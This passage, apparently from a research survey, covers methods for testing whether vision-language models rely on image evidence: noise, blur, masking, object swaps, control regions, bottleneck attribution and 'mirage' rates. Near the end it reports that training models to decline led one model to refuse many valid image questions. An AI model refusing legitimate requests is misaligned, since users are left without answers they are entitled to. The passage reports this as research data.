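Different methods can have very different effects at the same nominal strength. Besides adding noise and blacking out areas, Lan and colleagues deleted random visual tokens after the vision encoder. Deleting 75% of the tokens lowered the POPE accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B by only about 3%. Blacking out 75% of the picture lowered it by 18 points for both models, and 75% noise lowered it by 22 and 30 points respectively.

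Deleting tokens has such a mild effect partly because the encoder has already mixed information from different parts of the image. Lan and colleagues found that tokens from different regions become increasingly alike in the encoder's later layers, so many of the deleted tokens may have been nearly redundant.

Whether noise or blackout does more harm depends on the amount and the benchmark. On POPE, 50% noise did less harm than 50% blackout for six of the seven models, but 75% noise did more harm than 75% blackout for all seven. On AMBER, 75% blackout did more harm than 75% noise for every model. The models mentioned an average of 50% of the listed objects with clean pictures, 46% with noise and 36% with blackout. AMBER's pictures are different from POPE's, and if they are larger, resizing would have averaged out more of the noise.

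The two methods also rank the models differently on POPE. Qwen3-VL-32B scored highest with 75% black and second lowest with 75% noise, while LLaVA-1.5 went from lowest to second highest. This difference in ranking is uncertain because the blackout scores range only from 0.76 to 0.81, each with a sampling error of about 0.02, and another 300 questions could easily change their order. The noise scores vary too widely to be explained by chance, from 0.54 to 0.75. It is safer to conclude that heavy noise separates models that blackout barely distinguishes.

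Some of that separation may come from image size. POPE's photographs are typically 640 pixels along the longer side. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks them to fit its 336 × 336 encoder, which averages away roughly half of the noise variance, but Gemma 3 enlarges them to 896 × 896, which doesn't. Gemma's low score could therefore reflect a noisier input as well as greater sensitivity to noise. On A-OKVQA and MME, the models ranked in almost the same order under noise as under blackout, but that order was also close to their ranking on clean images.

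No simple formula converts one method's strength into another's. The detectability $d'$ used earlier works for noise because it measures the difference between two pictures relative to the randomness that hides it. A black rectangle hides everything under it and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so $d'$ is zero for a chair it covers and infinite for a chair outside it. Blur adds no randomness, so $d'$ would depend mostly on how the software rounds pixel values.

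A researcher can match the methods by their effect, for example by adjusting each until a classifier trained on the vision encoder's output identifies the relevant object equally often. This match holds only for that encoder and kind of object, and a better classifier might give a different one. A researcher can also match the methods by how much they reduce a reference model's accuracy, but then that model's accuracy can no longer show which method is more damaging. Testing each method at several strengths and reporting the whole curve is usually more informative, because a comparison at one strength can depend entirely on which strength the researcher chose.

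### Removing or replacing one object

Editing an image can test the evidence for a particular answer more directly. Lan and colleagues took POPE questions about objects that were present in the image and changed only the object. They painted it black along its outline, covered it with a black box, or used Gemini 3 to replace it with something unrelated. After checking the edited images by hand, they had 117 object swaps. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

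| Model | Clean | Black outline | Black box | Object swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 94 | 67 | 46 | not tested |

A model asked whether a masked chair is present can reasonably say "yes", because a black shape may show the chair's outline and a box in front of a desk may have a chair behind it. When the object is instead replaced with a different one, the replacement is in plain view and the correct answer is "no". Six models still said "yes" 27–63% of the time. With clean pictures, they falsely reported only 1–12% of absent objects in the run that allowed "unknown". Many of the "yes" answers after a swap were evidently due to the surroundings or traces of the original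 object.

The black box and the swap give opposite impressions of some models. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" more often than any other model when a box hid the object, which could suggest that it depended least on the object. After a swap, it answered "yes" less often than all but one other model. It may have inferred that a hidden object was still there but recognized that a replaced one was gone. Whether the object was hidden or replaced made little difference to LLaVA-1.5's answers.

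Lan and colleagues also asked for a list of objects and checked where the original object's name ranked among all possible first tokens. The swap lowered its median rank from 85th to 458th. They conclude that models represent the object only weakly even when it is visible, but a rank of 85th is poor evidence for that, because a list can begin with any other object in the picture, a number or a bullet point. The fall in rank is more meaningful because it shows that the object affected the output.

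An edit can also add an object. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding* used an image editor to insert whatever the question asked about. On POPE, the models then almost always answered "yes", with little uncertainty. This tests whether new visual evidence can change the answer, not what the model would say without evidence. On MME, which also asks about landmarks and film posters, the editor often failed to make the requested change, so the models' outputs stayed close to those for the original images. A researcher who didn't inspect the edited images could mistake this for low visual dependence.

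Inpainting, in which a generator fills in part of a picture, can remove an object without leaving a hole, but it can also introduce other changes. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) masked the centre of 4,000 photographs and had three versions of Stable Diffusion restore it, prompted with human captions of the originals. They then had three other models describe the results. Although the aim was to restore the original content, a man in a blue shirt became a woman in a blue shirt in one description, and a tennis player's blue shorts became black in another.

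When Yashwante and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to fill in image centres they had completely blacked out, the similarity in meaning between LLaVA's captions and the human ones fell by 5% with version 1.5, 3% with version 2 and 30% with version 3. The larger drop with version 3 may be due more to the settings than to inpainting. The researchers ran that version at reduced strength, which may have left some of the black in place, because higher settings either overwrote much of the picture or left the hole blank.

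After inpainting, attention in a separate vision encoder changed more inside the filled region than outside it, and the difference grew in later layers. Inpainting thus seems to disturb the rest of the picture less than noise over the whole image would, but the disturbance is concentrated where a test of one object needs a clean comparison.

A researcher can use a second edit to check whether artefacts of the filling changed the answer. To test whether an answer depends on a chair, the researcher has the generator make one version without the chair and another with a similar chair redrawn in the same place. If the answer changes only when the chair is missing, artefacts are an unlikely explanation. If it also changes when the chair is redrawn, the edit has altered something else that matters. The researcher needs several versions of each edit because a generator can draw a convincing chair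 in one attempt and an object more like a stool in the next.

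## From the whole image to one piece of evidence

Adding noise to a whole picture hides a chair, the desk beside it and the rest of the room. If the model's answer changes, it depended on something in the picture, but not necessarily on the chair. To test whether the answer depends on the chair, a researcher has to add noise only to the chair.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, compared the two approaches on a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters. They paired MSCOCO photographs with objects in them, about 1,000 pairs in all, and asked the model whether each object was there. They added Gaussian noise either to the whole photograph or only inside a rectangle around the object (its bounding box). The table gives the average probability of "yes", counting only "yes" and "no".

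| Noise level (0–999) | 0 | 200 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.837 | 0.797 | 0.642 | 0.472 | 0.300 | 0.085 |
| Object's box only | 0.837 | 0.770 | 0.574 | 0.456 | 0.387 | 0.347 |

At noise level 800, the probability of "yes" was close to zero when the whole image was noised, but was still 0.35 when the surroundings were clean. Fedzechkina and colleagues attribute the difference to context, since an office makes a chair likely even when the chair isn't visible.

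Up to level 500, however, noise in the box alone lowered "yes" slightly more than noise everywhere. Lost evidence can't easily explain this, because whole-image noise damages the object just as much and also damages the context. So noising one region has side effects of its own, perhaps because a grainy rectangle in an otherwise clean photograph looks like some other object.

### Noising one region and a control

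The researcher must first identify which pixels belong to the object. Zhang, whose blur experiments were described earlier, automated this step. Software extracts the main noun phrase from the question, such as "spoon" from "Is there a spoon in the image?". Grounding-DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a phrase describes, draws a box, and SAM, a segmentation model, traces the object inside it. Zhang then expands the outline by four pixels.

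Let $M$ be 1 inside the outline and 0 elsewhere. Forward diffusion restricted to that region gives

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x_0 + M\odot\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\varepsilon\right)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The researcher then repeats the test with a mask $C$ of equal area somewhere else in the picture. If $D$ is the fall in the answer's log-odds, the effect specific to the evidence is

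$$D_{\text{specific}} = D(M) - D(C)$$

*MedLVR* (2026) reports the same difference for accuracy, on medical images in which experts had marked the relevant region. A baseline model's accuracy fell 4.7 percentage points more when a mask covered the expert's region than when it covered a random region of equal area (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.1). *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) reports the difference for answer margins, also on medical images.

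A single control region may be unusually important or unimportant. *Evidence-RL* (2026) therefore uses several, all matched in area and separate from the evidence, to estimate how much the output changes when irrelevant parts of the same picture change. With 19 controls, an evidence region that was no more important than the controls would have the largest effect only one time in twenty.

Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, found a much larger specific effect in Qwen3.5-4B on questions about small details in high-resolution photographs. Masking the relevant region lowered accuracy by 22.1 percentage points more than masking an equal area elsewhere. When they instead kept only the visual tokens inside the evidence box, accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 60.1% for the full image and 38.0% for an equal area of other tokens. The small region was therefore enough for most of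 the questions the model could answer. But they removed the other tokens after the encoder had processed the whole image, so the remaining tokens may have carried some information about the surroundings.

An area-matched control is more informative for noise than for blur. Noise adds grain to a blank wall just as it does to the chair, so a control on the wall can show how grain affects the model's output. Blurring the wall changes almost nothing, so that control can't show how an out-of-focus patch affects the output.

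### The visual sensitivity index

Zhang's September 2026 study measured region-level dependence in six open-weight VLMs of 7 to 32 billion parameters. It used Gaussian blur, not noise. The visual sensitivity index (VSI) is the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions before and after the blur:

$$\mathrm{VSI} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(\cdot\mid x,q)\,\|\,f(\cdot\mid x_\sigma,q)\big)$$

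where $f$ is the model's distribution, $q$ is the question and $x_\sigma$ is the picture with the relevant region blurred, normally with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. The questions came from POPE, from MMVP, which tests visual details that CLIP tends to miss, and from HallusionBench, which includes illusions and charts.

Zhang called a question insensitive if its VSI was below 0.05. Depending on the model and benchmark, 40% to 97% of questions were insensitive. The table compares three ways of damaging the image, using Qwen3-VL-8B and 200 questions.

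| Damage | Median VSI | Insensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Blur on the relevant region | 0.09 | 41.5% |
| Patches hiding part of the picture | 0.09 | 42.0% |
| Blur on the whole picture | 2.78 | 6.0% |

The model responds to blur in general, so a whole-image test would have suggested that nearly every answer depended on the image. It would also have ranked the questions differently. Across all models and benchmarks, the rank correlation between region and whole-image VSI averaged only 0.24.

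The difference between 41.5% and 6% fits the idea that the model gets much of its evidence from the surroundings. But blurring the whole image also damages a larger area and makes the entire photograph look out of focus. Zhang did not blur an equal area elsewhere as a control. The missing control matters mainly for the 58.5% of questions on which the output changed, because some of those changes could be side effects of blurring. Interpreting the other 41.5% depends on whether the blur removed the evidence and whether the measure could detect a change.

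The blur may not always have removed the evidence, since a large red bus is still a large red shape when blurred. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) argues more generally that a model can be robust to slight noise or blur in a region and still rely heavily on that region.

Questions about absent objects are a bigger problem, because there is no object to blur. Zhang's software was supposed to blur the whole picture when the detector found nothing, but it did so for fewer than 3% of POPE questions. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so if the sample kept that balance, the detector must usually have drawn a box around something else. Blurring a fork shouldn't change a correct "no" about a spoon, so even a model that based its answer on the picture would count as insensitive.

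The cutoff also misses some real changes. If blur lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.93, the KL divergence is 0.04, just below the cutoff, although the log-odds have fallen by 2. Some of the insensitivity may also come from malfunctions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave degenerate, repetitive output on 333 of 500 POPE questions. Zhang excluded these cases from the accuracy scores but not from the VSI figures.

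### What the encoder probes add

The encoder probes from the first section come from this study. For the 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive, Zhang subtracts the share of questions on which the model's top answer changed (2% to 11%) from each classifier's accuracy at detecting the blur (0.72 to 0.79), and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 between encoder and output.

That subtraction makes the gap look too large. A classifier that detected nothing would still score 0.5, which would give Qwen3-VL-8B a gap of 0.48. The reported gap is 0.71. Zhang also selected the 83 questions because this model's output had barely changed on them, so its low rate of changed answers is largely a result of the selection. The rates for the other five models, 6% to 11%, are better evidence.

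On questions where the output did change, the same kind of classifier was more accurate, at 0.86 to 0.91. Zhang uses this to show that the classifiers could do better. The higher accuracy also suggests that the blur changed the pictures less on the other questions, which might be why the answers stayed the same.

Models from different families tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 across all pairs. Zhang concludes that insensitivity is a property of the questions and may reflect how developers train vision encoders. Part of the agreement could have a simpler cause, since every model received the same blurred pictures, including those in which the blur had missed the evidence or done little damage.

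Noise would allow a stricter test because the researcher can adjust it to the size of the object. For a uniform object that differs from its background by 0.2 standard deviations, lowering the detectability $d'$ to 0.5 requires an SNR of about 0.016 if the object is 20 × 20 pixels and 0.0006 if it is 100 × 100. At that detectability, even the best detector is right only 60% of the time. If the model's answer still didn't change, remnants of the object itself would be an unlikely explanation. Noise wouldn't solve the problem of absent objects, though. Zhang's percentages are for a particular blur, and the figures for noise could be considerably higher or lower.

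### Learning which region matters

A detector finds the object named in the question, which may not be the part of the picture that the model used. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead searched for the region with an optimiser. Their mask $m$ has a value for each pixel, from 1 (leave it alone) to 0 (perturb it fully). To find the smallest region whose removal destroys a classifier's score $f_c$ for a class $c$, they minimise

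$$\lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x_0;m)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ produces the perturbed picture and $\lambda$ is the price of perturbing a pixel. They also describe the opposite search, for the smallest region that is enough to preserve the score.

For one photograph of a truck, another method highlighted the back bumper. Perturbing the bumper raised the classifier's score for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, but perturbing a box based on the learned mask lowered the score considerably.

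Fong and Vedaldi tried replacing pixels with noise, blur or a constant colour. The optimiser sometimes found patterns that confused the classifier without removing the object. In one picture, it added sharp artefacts to the sky and left the pole intact. Noise and constant colours made this easier than blur did because they can create sharp contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by penalising irregular masks and shifting the picture slightly at random. The same risk applies to any method that learns where to put noise.

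*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a later version that fixes the area of the mask in advance and searches for the most influential region of that size. This makes the result easier to compare with a control region.

### Measuring the evidence in bits

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, moved the noise inside the network. Their method, information-bottleneck attribution, learns how much noise each location in a layer can tolerate before the classifier loses the answer. If $R$ is the layer's activations, the next layer receives

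$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

This is the blend from the section on noise schedules, with a separate weight $\lambda$ for each activation. At $\lambda = 1$ the activation passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ only noise passes. The noise $\varepsilon$ has the mean and variance that the activation normally has, so that later layers receive values in a familiar range. For each picture, the optimiser minimises

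$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal L_I$$

The first term is the classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The second is the information that gets through, and $\beta$ sets its price. $\mathcal L_I$ is the KL divergence between the distribution of $Z$ given the activation and the distribution of pure noise. For an activation that lies $r$ standard deviations from its mean, it is

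$$\tfrac12\left(\lambda^2r^2 + (1-\lambda)^2 - 1\right) - \ln(1-\lambda)$$

With $r = 2$, this comes to 0.04 bits at $\lambda = 0.1$, 1.18 bits at 0.5 and 4.9 bits at 0.9.

For example, one such activation might lie on a monkey's face and another on a tree behind it, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 for either one lets through 0.82 nats, which adds 0.08 to the total loss. If the information about the face lowers the classification loss by 0.30, the total falls by 0.22, so the optimiser lets it through. If the information about the tree lowers the classification loss by only 0.01, the total rises by 0.07, so the optimiser keeps the tree covered in noise and the tree scores zero bits.

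Averaged over pictures, $\mathcal L_I$ is never less than the true mutual information between $R$ and $Z$. For a Gaussian activation at $\lambda = 0.5$, it gives 0.64 bits where the true value is 0.50. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, because a location with zero bits then passes no information on. If the classifier still gives the right answer, it didn't need that location. Schulz and colleagues point out that the classifier may still use the location when there is no noise.

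They tested the method on two image classifiers, partly by checking whether the highest-scoring pixels lay inside the object's bounding box. They used 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which the box covered less than a third of the picture. For ResNet-50, 62% of these pixels were inside the box, compared with 47% for the best competing method and 17% for random scores. For VGG-16, the figures were 59%, 44% and 17%. The method had little or no lead when they removed tiles from the picture in order of importance. With ResNet-50, its best settings scored 0.573 with both small and larger tiles, while the best competitor scored 0.565 with small tiles and 0.577 with larger ones.

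The bounding-box test gives a method a high score for highlighting the object, even if the classifier relied on something else. Schulz and colleagues themselves give the example of a classifier that might recognise a locomotive by the tracks. A method that correctly highlighted the tracks would then score badly.

The method also uses the correct class to choose the noise. With one recommended setting, adding the noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.0% to 98.4%, because the optimiser had removed evidence for other classes. The method can therefore find support for an answer that the model never gave. A test of visual dependence should use the model's own answer as the target.

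*Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) adapted the method to CLIP without needing correct labels, and *TIB* (2026) continues this line of work. CLIP only scores how well an image and a text match, so these results don't directly explain an answer that a VLM generates. A bottleneck late in a VLM's encoder would give each token a score, but the token might contain information from elsewhere in the image.

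### Evidence in the surroundings

Even a perfectly placed mask can give a misleading result if the surroundings support the same answer. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) searched for several separate explanations of one classification. The network associated "boat" with parts of the boat, and also with the water and the sky. Noising the boat might therefore leave the answer unchanged, even if the network would also recognise the boat without the water. VLMs can behave similarly. In the object swaps, models kept reporting objects that were no longer there.

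A researcher can separate the effect of an object from that of its surroundings by running the model with noise on the object, on the surroundings, on both, and on neither. If the answer stays the same when either one is noised alone but changes when both are, each was sufficient without the other. If the answer changes whenever the object is noised but not when only the surroundings are, the surroundings probably contributed little.

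Some questions have no single relevant object. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) looks for relevant regions by changing parts of the picture and checking whether a model's answer changes. For a question about how many people were in a scene, it also identified background areas where adding something could change the count. A mask drawn around the people would leave out these areas, which are also evidence because the right answer depends on nobody else being there.

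### Outlines that give the object away

Noise that exactly covers a chair leaves a noisy patch shaped like a chair. Rong and colleagues measured how much a mask's shape can reveal by training a classifier on masks alone. The masks marked the pixels that various methods had rated as important in images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full pictures.

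A rectangular mask hides an object's outline but still reveals its position and approximate size. Inpainting avoids a visible patch, but Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that a generator may redraw what was hidden, such as a dog's snout. For convolutional networks, they propose layer masking, in which each layer processes only the unmasked part of the picture. With this method, ResNet-50 was still more than 70% accurate when half of the picture was removed in small squares.

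A simple check for a VLM is to add the same chair-shaped patch of noise to a photograph of a similar room without a chair. If the probability of "yes" rises, and a patch of another shape raises it less, the outline is acting as evidence of a chair.

### Two regions that are each enough

If a picture contains two chairs, noising one still leaves the other as a good reason to answer "yes". Testing them one at a time would suggest that the answer depended on neither.

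This is common in image classification. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divided pictures into a 7 × 7 grid and searched for the smallest sets of patches that preserved a classifier's confidence. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) applied this kind of search to 5,000 ImageNet pictures, requiring at least 90% of the original confidence. About 30% of the pictures had more than one sufficient set, even though the sets could share at most one patch.

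Information-bottleneck attribution has the same problem. Schulz and colleagues note that it may discard some evidence when a picture contains several examples of an object, so one of the two chairs could score zero bits.

Noising both chairs together solves this, but it requires knowing which regions to combine. A 7 × 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of patches and 18,424 groups of three, and each needs several draws of noise. Keeping one region clean and noising everything else often takes less compute. If the model still answers "yes" with only the left chair visible, and again with only the right one, each chair is sufficient for that answer.

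Such a result applies only to the exact region tested, because adding more of the original picture can change the answer again. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which a small set of pixels was enough for a classifier to recognise a ladybug. Restoring 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the classification to a newt.

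## What an unchanged answer does and does not show

Suppose a model's output for the color of a banana in a photograph is "yellow", and it stays "yellow" after a researcher adds diffusion noise to the photograph. The unchanged answer has at least five possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

| Why the answer stayed the same | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
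| The noise was too weak to remove the evidence | Add more noise | The answer changes at a higher noise level |
| Something else in the picture was enough | Noise the surroundings as well | The answer changes only when both are noised |
| The language prior gives the same answer | Remove the picture, then try pictures that contradict the prior | The text-only answer is the same, and the model gives it even when the picture contradicts it |
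| The model reads noisy pictures well | Add equal noise to a picture with a different correct answer | The model still tells the two pictures apart |
| The measure was too coarse | Use log-odds instead of accuracy | The log-odds fall although the answer stays the same |

If a model still answers "yellow" after noise is added to a photograph of a yellow banana, it may have used the picture, but its prior that bananas are yellow would probably be enough to produce that answer. Adding the same amount of noise to a photograph of a black banana is more informative. If the model answers "black", it can still read colour at that noise level. If it answers "yellow", the researcher should repeat the question with the clean photograph. If the answer changes to "black", the model can read the colour when it is visible, so the noise has probably hidden it. If the answer is still "yellow", the model is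 following its prior or misreading the picture.

A model can read a noisy picture only if some evidence survives, so the first and fourth explanations in the table often both apply. Testing several models on the same noised image of a black banana helps to tell the two explanations apart. If they all answer "black", the noise was weak, but if only one does, that model is unusually good at reading noisy images.

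### When the picture and the prior agree

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, prove that ordinary training barely distinguishes a model that uses images from one that ignores them when the question already predicts the answer. For the best possible model of each kind, the difference in training loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ignores image}} - \mathcal L_{\text{uses image}} = I(A;V\mid Q)$$

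The right side is the information that the image $V$ gives about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. If 95% of the bananas in the training data are yellow and the rest are black, looking at the picture can lower the loss by at most 0.20 nats, compared with 0.69 nats if half were black.

They define a model's grounding as the average KL divergence between its answers to the same question about two different images. This average is zero only if the model's answer probabilities never change with the image. A model can therefore have strong grounding and still answer "yellow" with or without a picture of a yellow banana.

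Asadi and colleagues write that systems whose outputs don't meaningfully shift when the image is removed are, by definition, not grounding their reasoning in it. They mean the distribution of responses to a type of question, and the claim is reasonable if the images vary enough. It doesn't hold for a single image that matches what the model would guess without it, because the model could use the image and still give the same answer.

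Their method for cleaning benchmarks, B-Clean, avoids much of this problem. They removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image. On the remaining questions, if one of these models keeps its image-free answer, that answer is wrong.

| Accuracy with images, on questions left by B-Clean | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
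| MMMU-Pro (general expert knowledge), 428 questions | 67.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), 514 questions | 41.1% | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy), 240 questions | 15.4% | 22.1% | 23.2% |

On MMMU-Pro, the models usually changed a wrong answer to the right one when given the images, so they often used them. On MicroVQA, this happened much less often. The models may have ignored the microscope images, or they may have used them and reached a different wrong answer. The filter also leaves a higher share of difficult or mislabelled questions than the original benchmark had, which lowers these scores.

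### Following medical cases from clean images to black ones

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, tracked each case as its image got worse. They tested three small open-weight models on three tasks: answering yes-or-no questions about radiology images, grading diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and identifying skin lesions. They asked the questions with and without an "I don't know" option, and their main results come from the version with it.

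They kept only the cases that a model answered correctly and confidently from the clean image. Confidence meant an entropy below 0.30 nats, which requires a probability of about 91% for one answer when there are two possible answers. MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, was the only one with enough such cases. LLaVA-Med was rarely confident and had 24 usable cases on one task, while Ovis had none. Their main results therefore cover only MedGemma, on cases it initially answered correctly and confidently.

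They took at most 64 cases for each correct answer to keep common diagnoses from dominating, which gave 256 retinal, 346 skin and 128 radiology cases. They damaged each image at 14 levels, with 13 increasing strengths of Gaussian noise or blur followed by a black image. They added the noise directly to the pixel values and clipped the results to the normal range.

The population-level breaking threshold is the first noise level at which the share of confident, correct answers falls to what a model could score by always giving the same answer. That score was 25% for the retinal cases, 18.5% for the skin cases and 50% for the radiology cases. The mirage rate is the share of cases in which MedGemma still answered at the threshold, right or wrong, instead of choosing "I don't know".

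| Images | Damage | Threshold level | Mirage rate | Correct | Correct and confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Noise | 4 | 64.8% | 27.0% | 9.8% |
| Retina | Blur | 7 | 16.0% | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| Skin | Noise | 3 | 100.0% | 36.4% | 14.5% |
| Skin | Blur | 5 | 100.0% | 35.0% | 16.2% |
| Radiology | Noise | 8 | 84.4% | 67.2% | 40.6% |
| Radiology | Blur | 7 | 86.7% | 67.2% | 48.4% |

Hao and Floresca state that the threshold doesn't show that visual evidence has disappeared, or that any particular answer is independent of it. The skin results confirm this. The prompt was the same for every skin picture, so MedGemma could not be expected to score above 18.5% without using the picture. At the noise threshold it was right 36.4% of the time, so some of the answers counted in the 100% mirage rate must have depended on the image. Accuracy didn't fall to 18.5% until noise level 10, seven levels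 above the threshold.

The threshold comes so early because only confident answers count toward it. In the radiology cases under noise, the answers for 26.6% of the sample were still correct at the threshold but no longer confident. A test of accuracy alone would have recorded no change in those cases.

The radiology questions differ in wording, so the text could help more there. With a black image, MedGemma answered 63.3% of the cases correctly, nearly as many as at the threshold. Under noise, 37 cases stayed correct at every level, including black, and under blur 32 did. The correct answer was "no" for 34 of the 37 and 28 of the 32. These answers stayed correct because the question or a tendency to answer "no" was enough, and Hao and Floresca rightly don't count them as robust.

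MedGemma's accuracy on the radiology cases was 48.4% at noise level 10, lower than with a black picture. The later rise reflects how the model responds to black pictures, so a response curve that ends with a black picture can look like a recovery.

#### Can the question alone predict the answer?

To measure how much the text helps, Hao and Floresca used the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) from *Mirage Probes*:

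$$\mathrm{PHI} = \log p(\text{correct answer}\mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{correct answer}\mid \text{null question})$$

They computed it without any image, and the null question was "What is the answer?" followed by the usual options. It averaged 1.84 nats on the full set of radiology questions, so the real question typically made the correct answer about six times as likely as the null question did.

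Cases that MedGemma still answered at the threshold tended to have a higher PHI than cases in which it chose "I don't know". In a random pair with one case of each kind, the answered case has the higher PHI 67% of the time under noise and 65% under blur, where 50% would mean no relationship. The prior therefore seems to explain part of why MedGemma kept answering. On the retinal and skin tasks, the wording never varied, so PHI can't separate easy questions from hard ones.

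We also can't tell from PHI whether the model would answer correctly from the text. PHI is 1.8 when the answer's probability rises from 1% to 6%, although the answer remains unlikely, and only 0.05 when it rises from 90% to 95%, although the model would almost certainly be right. The results of a noise test should therefore also include the text-only answer and its probability.

#### Noise against blur

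In the table, noise reaches the threshold at a lower level than blur on retinal and skin images, but at a higher level on radiology images. The level numbers for noise and blur aren't matched, however, and image size also affects the order. When Hao and Floresca resized the images to MedGemma's input size before damaging them, noise reached the threshold two levels earlier than blur on all three tasks.

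The largest contrast in the table, 64.8% against 16.0% on retinal images, also comes mostly from the threshold, since most of it disappears when we compare noise and blur at similar accuracy. At level 7, accuracy was 5.5% with noise and 7.4% with blur, and MedGemma still answered in 23% of the noised cases and 16% of the blurred ones.

The choice of reference has a similar effect. Hao and Floresca also calculated the threshold using the most common answer among all the cases MedGemma had initially answered correctly and confidently, before balancing the sample. This raised the mirage rate for blurred retinal images from 16.0% to 71.9%. Random variation in the noise mattered much less, since four draws gave the same threshold for each task.

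#### Whether "I don't know" means the model noticed

MedGemma's "I don't know" answers do not show that it detected that evidence was missing. It chose that option for all 256 black retinal pictures when the option came last in the list, but never when Hao and Floresca moved it to the first or a middle position.

When the answer options were reversed, the model chose F for 99.1% of heavily noised retinal images. F had also been its most common answer before the reversal, when it meant "I don't know" rather than "no retinopathy". The pattern didn't hold under a third ordering, so a preference for F doesn't fully explain the results. A switch to "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence that the model's answer depended on the image, unless the switch still happens when the options are reordered.

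Hao and Floresca could also predict from MedGemma's internal activations whether it would answer or abstain at the threshold. Their classifiers ranked a random answered case above a random abstained one 90–99% of the time. With activations from the clean image, they still did so 71–83% of the time, so part of the tendency was present without any noise. On retinal images, abstention depended on the order of the answer options, so the classifiers may have partly detected MedGemma's response to the option list.

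### What counts as a mirage

Several groups now publish a "mirage rate", but they measure different things. Asadi and colleagues count a response as a mirage if the model describes an image that nobody supplied and shows no sign of uncertainty. In *Mirage Probes*, a response to a real image counts as mirage-like if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image. The second definition includes many answers that the image supports but that the model would have given anyway. The paper treats it as a proxy because outputs alone can't show whether the model used the image.

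Suppose MedGemma is given a noised retinal photograph and still grades it correctly. Hao and Floresca count that as a mirage if the noise is at the threshold. Asadi and colleagues don't, because MedGemma was given an image. *Mirage Probes* counts it as a mirage only if the answer stays the same without an image.

The definitions can select opposite kinds of question. For the Ovis model on radiology questions, *Mirage Probes* found that mirage-like responses tended to occur with a low PHI (a correlation of −0.36), whereas in Hao and Floresca's radiology cases, continued answering was associated with a high PHI. The models and prompts also differed, so the definition may not be the only reason for the opposite results.

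Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models on 200 questions about missing images. All of them described non-existent visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Adding an ordinary instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

Newer models make similar errors. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, with correct, unrelated and black images. The reported mirage rates of 57.3–75.0% are shares of all inputs, including the quarter that had the correct image. When the image was wrong or black, the models answered 76–100% of the time.

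Ahmed and colleagues define a mirage more narrowly, excluding responses to an unrelated image that point out the mismatch or describe what the image really shows. By this definition, the models they tested had mirage rates of 45.0–88.2% on blank and wrong images. Training the models to decline such questions lowered the rates to 2.9–18.1%, but one model then also refused to answer questions on about 3.5–25.0% of valid images, depending on the training run.

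None of these three studies added noise to the images, so their rates don't measure how often an answer that stays the same under noise comes from the prior. But they make this a serious possibility, even for recent frontier models, because a model that readily answers without an image can also answer when noise has hidden everything relevant.

### Robustness or reliance

If one model keeps more of its answers under noise than another, it may rely less on the picture, or it may be better at reading damaged pictures. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *UMM-JEPA*, faced this ambiguity when they compared their new model with a baseline, Qwen-VL, on 300 questions with half of the image patches zeroed. Accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points for UMM-JEPA and 2.3 for Qwen-VL. They note that the larger fall fits stronger reliance on the picture but is "equally compatible with lower robustness to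 missing pixels".

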